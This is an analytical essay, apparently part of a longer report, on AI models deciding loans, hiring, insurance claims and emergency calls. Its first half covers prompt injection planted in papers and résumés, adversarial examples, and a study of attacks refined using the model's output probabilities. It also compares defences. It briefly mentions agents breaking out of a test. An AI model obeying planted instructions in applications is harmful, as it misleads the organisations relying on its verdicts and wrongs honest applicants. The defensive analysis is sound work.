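Suppose a bank's model assesses 10,000 loan applications a year and also has an email account and access to every customer's records. The bank takes away the email account and limits the model to one application at a time. The model can no longer leak 10,000 files to a stranger. But if it was wrongly refusing 200 people a year, it will keep doing so, because the bank has not changed how the model decides.

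Rescorla argues that defences that assume the model is compromised and limit the damage it can do may prevent harmful side effects, but cannot stop an attack that manipulates the model to "give a positive review". He cites the discovery of hidden instructions of this kind in 18 research papers on a preprint site, apparently intended for models that help assess papers. It is unclear whether they worked. Such an attack does not require the model to have any tools, because the paper's author wants only a favourable review.

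Older image classifiers are further evidence that a narrow range of answers offers little protection. They could only choose a label from a list, yet researchers made a 3D-printed turtle that one classifier labelled a rifle, and glasses that fooled facial recognition. In each case the system gave an answer its designers allowed, but for the wrong object. Rescorla notes that an attacker can often develop such an object on one classifier and use it against another that he cannot access.

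An organisation can still let a model give one verdict but not the other. The largest Medicare Advantage insurers say that their automation may approve requests but not deny them. Suppose a model with this restriction receives 100 requests, approves 60 and passes 40 to staff. It cannot cause a false denial by itself, but any false approvals among the 60 take effect, and staff may make mistakes with the other 40. If staff also had to confirm the 60 approvals, the model would be an adviser rather than a gatekeeper, and errors would depend on how well staff reviewed its advice. Limits like these move decisions to people without making the decisions easier to get right.

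### An experiment with restricted answers

In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) tested Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that cannot write text. Jev receives a description of a situation and a list of permitted actions, and it returns one of the actions along with a probability for each. Wu and Lim combined 17 user requests with 30 harmful goals to make 510 cases. In the main version, Jev could complete the user's task, use the same tool again or take the attacker's action. The attacker could change only one piece of outside content that Jev received. Without an attack, Jev chose safely in all 510 cases.

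Jev chose the attacker's action in nine cases, or 1.8 percent, when given attack texts written for ordinary language models. The attacks changed its probabilities more often than its choices, raising the average probability of the harmful action by 4.3 percentage points. Wu and Lim then let the attacker see these probabilities and make 24 more attempts per case. They counted a success only if Jev chose the harmful action in at least three of five new runs. Successes rose from 9 to 18, or 3.5 percent.

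The attacker's success rate differed greatly between goals. The attacker succeeded in 14 of the 17 cases where the goal was an emergency dispatch, but in only 4 of the other 493. A gatekeeper makes one kind of decision thousands of times, so its operator needs the success rate for that decision, and an average over 30 goals could be badly misleading.

Wu and Lim also looked for what the successful cases had in common. The table groups the cases by how far the safe action was ahead of the harmful one under the original attack text and by how much of the content the attacker wrote.

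| Lead of the safe action | Attacker wrote most of the content | Attack was part of a larger text |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 percentage points, or already behind | 1 of 1 succeeded | 12 of 12 |
| More than 10 points | 4 of 29 | 1 of 468 |

This analysis is exploratory, and all 13 cases in the top row share the emergency goal. If the pattern holds more widely, it is a problem for gatekeepers, because every gatekeeper has borderline applicants, for whom the two verdicts are nearly tied, and applicants often write most of their own files.

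The study covers one version of one commercial model and measures which action the model chose, not whether the action would have succeeded. It did not include a comparison with models that write text, so it cannot show that restricted answers are safer. It also did not test verdicts on people. Jev's attackers wanted an action that the user had not requested, whereas a dishonest applicant wants "approve", an answer that a gatekeeper routinely gives to honest applicants. The dishonest applicant's task may therefore be easier.

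### Filters and better models

Defences that act on the model or its input can considerably reduce successful manipulation. Attacks succeeded 2.2 percent of the time against the filter that Wang and colleagues trained, 5.9 percent against PromptArmor, and 22.8 percent against the best defence that only changed the prompt. If 1,000 applicants each planted an instruction that works 40 percent of the time without protection, about 400 would succeed, compared with about 22 at the filter's rate of 2.2 percent. The filter reduced the protected models' usefulness by about 1 percent, and PromptArmor reduced it by about 4 percent.

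Those tests left out attacks refined by automated search, because these are harder to mount against commercial models. The filter also looks for commands, so it might miss a sentence that merely calls an applicant exceptionally well qualified. In the résumé experiment, such a claim moved an applicant up about four places in one model's ranking.

The newest models are harder to manipulate even without a filter. In tests on agents, single attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 percent of the time, but the rate for verdicts on applications could be higher or lower. David C recommends logging enough to notice failed attempts, since an attacker will probably need several. For a gatekeeper, this means keeping copies of medical or financial documents that thieves might want. He also warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether, and says a language model may be the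 wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

### Checks, caps and delays

Some protections work even when the model is wrong. A lender can ask the tax office for a borrower's income instead of having a model read it from a payslip the borrower supplied. A forged payslip and a planted instruction both fail against this check, because neither changes the tax record. Utah's drug list works the same way, since nothing a patient types can add a drug to it. These checks stop approvals based on a false fact, but they can cause false denials when a record is missing or out of date. A borrower who started a better-paid job last month may be refused a loan she can afford.

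A cap limits the size of an error but doesn't make one less likely. If Freysa could have released at most $500 a day, the fund would have lost about 1 percent of its money to the winning message. The cap has to cover the total as well as each payment, or an attacker will split one claim into many. It also makes honest people with large claims wait. A job interview has no amount to cap, but an organisation can cap the number of automatic verdicts, including refusals. If an insurer's software normally denies 200 claims a day, a counter could stop it at 300 and alert a manager, which would limit the damage from a faulty update. A storm that brought in thousands of claims would also trigger the alarm.

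Delaying a decision stops only the errors that someone notices before it takes effect. A bank can hold the first payment to a new account for a day and message the customer, who will know at once if she did not order it. Customers who did order their payments also have to wait a day. When an insurer stops paying for a nursing facility, the patient's departure is hard to reverse, so the insurer could keep paying until an outside reviewer has ruled on her appeal. If that took five days at £400 a day, each unsuccessful appeal would cost the insurer £2,000. Delay does not help someone who needs an ambulance, because waiting harms her.

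A system also needs a default for cases it cannot settle, and the safer default depends on which error does more harm. An emergency line should put the caller through to a person, while a payment system should hold the money. For a blood thinner, both renewing and refusing can be dangerous, so a clinician has to review the case. Wu and Lim's results suggest that this kind of rule can also stop attacks. Jev outputs a confidence score with each choice, and it chose the harmful action with a score of 0.7 or more in only one of the 18 successful attacks. Software that carried out only choices scoring at least 0.7 would have stopped the other 17. However, staff would also have to handle every legitimate case below that threshold, and someone could try to overwhelm them by submitting ambiguous cases.

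An office can also separate the evidence from the instructions by keeping the applicant's words away from the step that decides. One model reads a résumé and fills in a form with fixed fields, such as years of experience, and ordinary software applies the employer's rule to the form. The form has no field for empty praise or a command to rank the candidate first. The model might still enter ten years of experience when the résumé supports five, but a recruiter can check that number against the résumé more easily than a general judgment that the candidate is excellent. However, the form leaves out anything its designer did not foresee, such as an unusual career that suits the job. Marking the applicant's text as data within a single prompt is easier but less dependable, and in the résumé tests it worked for some models and not for others.

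### The five gatekeepers compared

How much these protections can achieve depends on the decision. The table compares the five kinds of gatekeeping.

| Case | Authority the system holds | Who writes the input | Independent check | Can the decision be undone? | Who notices an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription renewals in Utah | Renews existing prescriptions, though a physician must approve each one during the first phase | The patient, plus pharmacies' records | Drug list and dispensing records | The next renewal can change, but harm from pills already taken may last | The patient or pharmacist, perhaps only after symptoms appear |
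| Insurance | Flags requests and bills, and forecasts how long care should last | Doctors and hospitals, plus the insurer's data on past patients | Medical records and, on appeal, an outside reviewer | Money can be repaid, but missed care may not help later | The patient notices a denial, and the insurer looks for false approvals |
| Hiring | Determines whose résumés a recruiter reads | The applicant | Very little before the interview | Rarely, once someone else has the job | An interviewer may notice a false approval, but usually nobody notices a false denial |
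| Credit | Settles some small loans and advises on others | The applicant, plus records of past payments | Income and payment records | A refused applicant can try again, but a bad loan is hard to recover | The lender sees defaults, but not which refused applicants would have repaid |
| Emergency calls | Advises on urgency, and on non-emergency lines controls who reaches a dispatcher | The caller, and sometimes a nurse | A dispatcher who hears the call | No | The caller, if she rings again, or the hospital |

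Taking away tools would do almost nothing to make résumé screening safer. The software already cannot pay anyone or prescribe anything, so judged by its tools alone, it would probably rank among the safest of the five. The risk arises because the applicant writes nearly all the evidence, there is little to check it against, and a qualified person whom the software ranks too low will probably never find out. The employer would gain more from reading a random sample of the low-ranked résumés.

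Mistakes on emergency calls are the hardest to correct afterwards, but a dispatcher who hears the call can judge it without relying on the software's account. On an automated non-emergency line, the dispatcher hears the call only if the software transfers it, so the same centre can have a good independent check on its emergency line and almost none on its non-emergency line.

### A better model or a better check

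An organisation with a limited budget may have to choose between improving its model and improving the check on it. Suppose a council uses a model to assess 40,000 applications a year for a £600 heating grant, and the model wrongly approves 3 percent of them, or 1,200. A comparison with tax records catches three quarters of these mistakes before the council pays, at a cost of £20 each in staff time. The council loses £600 on each of the other 300.

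In the basic formula for expected harm, halving the error rate and halving the share of uncaught errors have the same effect, since either leaves 150 wrongful payments. The results differ once the cost of catching errors is included. Let *N* be the number of decisions, *e* the error rate, *u* the share of errors not caught, *H* the harm of an uncaught error and *C* the cost of catching one. The total is

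*N* × *e* × (*u* × *H* + (1 − *u*) × *C*).

The council's errors now cost £198,000 a year. Halving the error rate reduces this to £99,000, and halving the uncaught share reduces it to £111,000. The better model saves £12,000 more because fewer mistakes need correcting. This difference is always *N* × *e* × *C* ÷ 2, so it is small when errors are cheap to catch.

Manipulation can reverse the order. Suppose another 1,000 ineligible people apply with a planted text that wins approval 60 percent of the time, and the tax records expose three quarters of them too.

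| Change | Honest mistakes only | With 1,000 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| None | £198,000 | £297,000 |
| Half the honest mistakes, same resistance to attack | £99,000 | £198,000 |
| Half the honest mistakes, half the successful attacks | £99,000 | £148,500 |
| Half the share of uncaught errors | £111,000 | £166,500 |

If the new model makes fewer mistakes on honest applications but resists planted text no better than the old one, the better check saves £31,500 more than the new model. If the new model also halves the share of attacks that succeed, it saves £18,000 more than the check. The council could not use a supplier's accuracy figures for honest applications to work out which of these models it was buying.

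These totals leave out the households that the model wrongly refuses. If there are 1,000 of them, a model that also halved the number of wrongful refusals would spare 500, but a better check on approvals would spare none, because the council only checks approvals. To catch wrongful refusals, the council would have to check refusals against the tax records as well.

The choice also depends on whether the fact behind the decision is on record. Income is, so the council might be able to catch nearly every false approval. If it caught all of them, the cost would fall to £24,000 a year, or £36,000 with the attackers, which is far less than either model could achieve. No database records whether a patient recovering from a stroke needs two more weeks in a nursing facility. An independent check requires a second clinician to examine her, at perhaps £150 instead of £20, and the two clinicians may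 disagree. In such cases, a model that makes fewer mistakes could well be the better purchase.

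## How the law divides responsibility between model makers and users

An organisation's choice between a better model and better checks on the model's decisions depends partly on who is liable for errors. The European Union regulates both the companies that build models and the organisations that give them authority. The United States has no comparable federal law, so courts there apply older rules on employment and credit to AI, and some states have written their own rules.

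### Two sets of rules in Europe

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose models by what they can do. The developer must document the model and give companies that build on it the information they need. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The developer must then test it, including by attacking it, reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor object to such thresholds.

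The Act also has rules for "high-risk" systems, a category that depends on use. According to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a system counts as high-risk if it belongs to a regulated product that needs an outside assessment before sale, as many medical devices do, or if its maker intends it for a sensitive use listed in the Act's Annex III. The table compares that list, based on the wording in Springlex (2024) and a summary by INNOQ, with the decisions AI gatekeepers make.

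| Use | On the Annex III list? |
|---|---|
| Recruiting and selecting job applicants | Yes |
| Assessing whether a borrower is creditworthy | Yes |
| Detecting financial fraud | No, the list makes an exception for it |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance | Yes |
| Deciding a private insurer's claims | Not named |
| Classifying emergency calls, dispatching ambulances and triaging emergency patients | Yes |
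| Renewing prescriptions | Not named, though the software may count as a medical device |

A program like nH Predict, which forecasts nursing stays, might therefore fall outside the list when a private insurer uses it. If a public health service used the same program to decide who qualifies for care, the program would probably be covered, because the list includes eligibility for public services. The exception for fraud keeps software that can freeze an honest customer's account off the list. It is also unclear whether an automated non-emergency line "classifies emergency calls" when someone with chest pain calls it.

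Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, which its instructions for use must state. The system must also withstand outsiders who try to change its output by exploiting its weaknesses, including with inputs designed to make a model make a mistake. A command hidden in a résumé would seem to be such an input. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

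Most of these duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. The *deployer*, the organisation that uses it, must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A deployer can become a provider by changing the system's intended purpose. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants, for example, takes on the provider's duties, even though it cannot retrain the model.

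The articles set no numerical standards, so they don't settle whether an error rate of 2 percent is appropriate or how many minutes a reviewer needs per case. Still, a doctor who signs a denial every 1.2 seconds is hardly providing effective oversight. The warning in the European Commission's experiment was ineffective, which suggests that awareness of automation bias is also a weak remedy.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, according to the National Law Review. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025. So for now the AI Act restrains companies that build powerful models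 more than it restrains employers and banks that give models authority, though EU data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions.

### Suing the vendor

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday, and that all of them rejected him. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. American laws against job discrimination count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. Mobley argues that an employer who hands part of its hiring to a vendor makes the vendor its agent, so the vendor is liable if its software discriminates.

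In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin, in the federal court in San Francisco, held that Mobley had not shown Workday to be an employment agency. That July she also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. But she let him pursue a claim of *disparate impact*, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group regardless of intent, on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. If his allegations were true, she reasoned, Workday's software did more than apply the employers' criteria by rote and was "participating in the decisionmaking process". By contrast, when an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by date of birth, the spreadsheet's maker takes no part in the decision. According to O'Hagan Meyer's *Can AI Discriminate?*, she also worried that if vendors could not be agents, employers could delegate discrimination to outside software, leaving applicants with little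 recourse.

Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that a vendor of hiring software can be an employer's agent even though the employer cannot inspect its scoring method. Agency normally requires control, but Chang says the law requires only a right of control, even one the employer rarely exercises. The employer can still switch the feature off, overrule it or end the contract. In Chang's view, a vendor's liability should depend on how much weight its output has in the decision. A vendor is an agent if its software rejects people before any human opens their files, but not if it only supplies a candidate database without scores. If the software only makes recommendations, the vendor's status depends on whether recruiters ever depart from them.

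Chang's test ties liability closely to authority, but it makes the vendor's liability depend on how its customers behave. Suppose two employers buy the same software. One interviews only the top twenty applicants on the software's list, and the other reads every file. The vendor could be an agent of the first employer but only a toolmaker for the second. Chang also treats a rejection within minutes as a sign that the vendor's software made the decision, but the rejection might equally come from a question the employer wrote, such as whether the applicant has a driving licence.

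California's employment regulations have included a similar idea since October 2025. They define an agent as anyone who exercises a function traditionally exercised by the employer, including through an automated system. Chang argues that the judge, California's regulators and Mobley's lawyers arrived at the theory independently, and that their agreement is strong evidence for it. But the regulators finished their text after the judge's ruling, and Mobley's lawyers are paid to argue for the theory.

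### One product or hundreds of employers

In May 2025 Lin allowed people aged 40 and over to join Mobley's age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. In September the plaintiffs asked her to certify classes that could include millions of applicants. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), Workday asked her on 10 November to refuse that request and dissolve the age group. She will hear both requests in March 2027. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

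The dispute over the classes is also about whether the danger lies in the model or in how employers use it. The core of the plaintiffs' motion, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, is the argument that Workday gave all its customers the same screening design, so a court can decide for everyone at once whether it harms protected groups. Workday replies that each customer chooses and configures its features, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. Millions of people may be able to sue together if the model is the cause. Otherwise, they may have to sue one at a time over what each employer did with it, which few could afford.

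According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' statements describe the same results, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair objection to blaming the software for a particular rejection, but it is weak evidence about whether the features have an effect, because most applications fail anyway. If a feature raised the rejection rate for older applicants from 95 to 97 percent, it would cut their chance of success by two fifths, yet nearly all of them would still report the same outcome. Detecting such an effect requires the outcomes and ages of many applicants. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data handed over in the case does not include it.

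### Reasons for refusing a loan

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", according to guidance from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *Circular 2023-03* (2023). The official commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and it has barely changed in over 20 years, as the law firm Skadden (2024) notes. In 2022 the bureau said that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons (ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022)). The lender remains responsible even if another company supplies the model, according to FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*.

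A lender that uses an old-fashioned scorecard can easily explain why it refused an applicant. Suppose she needs 600 points and gets 540, after losing 70 for her debts, 40 for a short credit history and 25 for a missed payment. Those deductions are the reasons, and anyone can check the sum.

A language model can also list reasons for a refusal, but it generates them like any other text, with no guarantee that they are the factors that led to the decision. The models in Roy and colleagues' tests tended to prefer whichever résumé came second. A model with that preference would be more likely to cite a rejected applicant's experience than the order of the résumés, and its explanation could be wrong even if it were fluent and specific.

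A lender can test a stated reason by changing that fact and running the application again. If the stated reason is the applicant's debts but the model still rejects her application without them, something else was also enough for a refusal. The stated reason could still be true, because her debts and her missed payment might each be sufficient, and then removing only one wouldn't change the result. To separate such causes, the lender has to test combinations of facts. Ten facts that can each be present or absent make 1,024 combinations, and because a model's answers vary, running each one 20 times would take 20,480 runs for a single applicant.

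It is easier for a lender to have the model extract facts from an applicant's documents and let a scorecard decide. The reasons the lender gives then describe what it scored. If the model misread the applicant's income, the refusal letter will give low income as a reason, and she can see the error and send her payslips.

The bureau has since marked its 2023 circular as archived, but the duty to give reasons comes from a statute and a regulation. On 21 July 2026, a new rule removed disparate impact from that regulation, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. A refused borrower in the United States is still entitled to reasons but can no longer object under this regulation that a neutral-looking model harms her group, while a rejected job applicant can make that objection but usually gets no reasons. Plaintiffs suing Eightfold, another vendor of hiring software,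 are trying to narrow this gap by applying the law on credit reports, which lets people see and dispute what a report contains about them.

### Colorado starts again

Colorado passed one of the first broad American laws on AI in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems and included a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

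DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the replacement for Colorado's 2024 AI law drops the duty to prevent discrimination. The new law focuses on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. It covers both developers and deployers, and the state's attorney general must write more detailed disclosure rules by the day it takes effect.

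The new law applies only where a system "materially influences" a consequential decision. The EU similarly exempts some listed systems that do not significantly affect the outcome, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. An organisation may be tempted to describe its software as merely advisory to avoid such rules. Experiments can test whether the software actually influences decisions. The ambulance programs tried in Sweden and Copenhagen were both advisory, but only the Swedish one clearly influenced dispatchers' decisions.

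### What each approach misses

Rules based on use apply only when someone has assigned the system a use. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were not screening applicants or dispatching ambulances, so no entry in Annex III covers them. Nor does the list cover a general chatbot that its maker does not intend for triage, even if millions of people ask it whether to go to hospital. Rules based on capability are better suited to these cases. But the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so even those rules may not have applied to the unreleased prototype that took part in the attack.

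Rules based on capability miss weak programs with great authority. Fitting a simple credit model with 50 inputs to a million past loans might take about 10¹⁰ operations, assuming 100 passes through the data and two operations per input. That is a million billion times below the EU's threshold, yet a bank could use the model to refuse loans to thousands of people.

Both sets of EU rules do not apply to programs that fall outside the Act's definition of AI, which is not meant to cover software that only executes rules written by people. Cigna's PxDx, which compares billing codes with a list, would probably be excluded, as would the function that ruined Knight Capital. Laws about the decision itself avoid this problem. California requires a qualified clinician to judge medical necessity, however simple the insurer's software is, and Chang's test for vendors is the same for an algorithm as for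 a human recruiter.

Agency law leaves a gap when an employer downloads a model and builds a screening tool from it without a contract with the developer. Chang concludes that the developer is then nobody's agent and that the employer alone is liable.

### Who could have prevented the error

Developers and vendors disagree with their customers about who should answer for a decision, and each side is right about some failures. Developers and vendors argue that the customer should, because the customer knows the applicants, sets the pass mark and chooses how much to trust the output. They add that a company selling to thousands of organisations cannot supervise them all, and Workday says more than 11,500 use its software. Customers reply that they cannot inspect the model, that they relied on the vendor's claims, and that a small clinic or employer has no staff who could test it.

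| Failure | Who is best placed to prevent it |
|---|---|
| The model obeys a command in an application | The developer by training it to resist, and the vendor by removing hidden text |
| The model ranks older applicants too low at many employers | The developer or vendor, since each employer sees only its own applicants |
| An update triples the error rate | The vendor, by testing the update before release |
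| A threshold refuses too many people who qualify | The organisation that sets it |
| A reviewer has 15 seconds per case | The organisation that employs her |
| An agent can reach payments it does not need | Whoever grants its permissions, usually the organisation using it |
| An agent breaks out of a developer's test | The developer |

Putting liability on the wrong party can leave a cheap remedy unused. Suppose a vendor could correct a bias against older applicants for £300,000, while each of its 500 customers would have to spend £10,000 to find and correct it alone. If only the customers are liable, and each expects to pay £2,000 in damages, none will spend the £10,000, even though the vendor could have prevented £1 million of harm for £300,000. If only the vendor is liable, an employer could save wages by cutting the time its recruiters spend on each file, and the vendor would pay any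 resulting damages.

Chang expects contracts to correct a poor allocation of responsibility, because vendors and employers already negotiate *indemnities*, in which one promises to cover the other's losses. A large bank can demand such a promise, but a small employer usually has to accept the vendor's terms, and the applicant has no part in the negotiation.

Many errors require two failures, such as a wrong verdict from the model and a reviewer too rushed to notice it. There is then no single correct way to divide responsibility for the harm between the model's maker and its user. Many legal systems let the victim recover the whole loss from either party, who can then pursue the other for its share. This helps a patient whose clinic has gone bankrupt, but it can make a vendor pay for a clinic's carelessness.

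These rules work only if someone brings a claim. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* reports that there have been few lawsuits over AI hiring tools, and that experts suggest many applicants don't know employers use them. A vendor that expects one in a thousand wrongly rejected applicants to sue will treat £10,000 in damages as a cost of about £10 per error. Colorado's duty to give notice could therefore have more effect than its modest wording suggests, because a person who knows that software influenced a decision can at least ask how.
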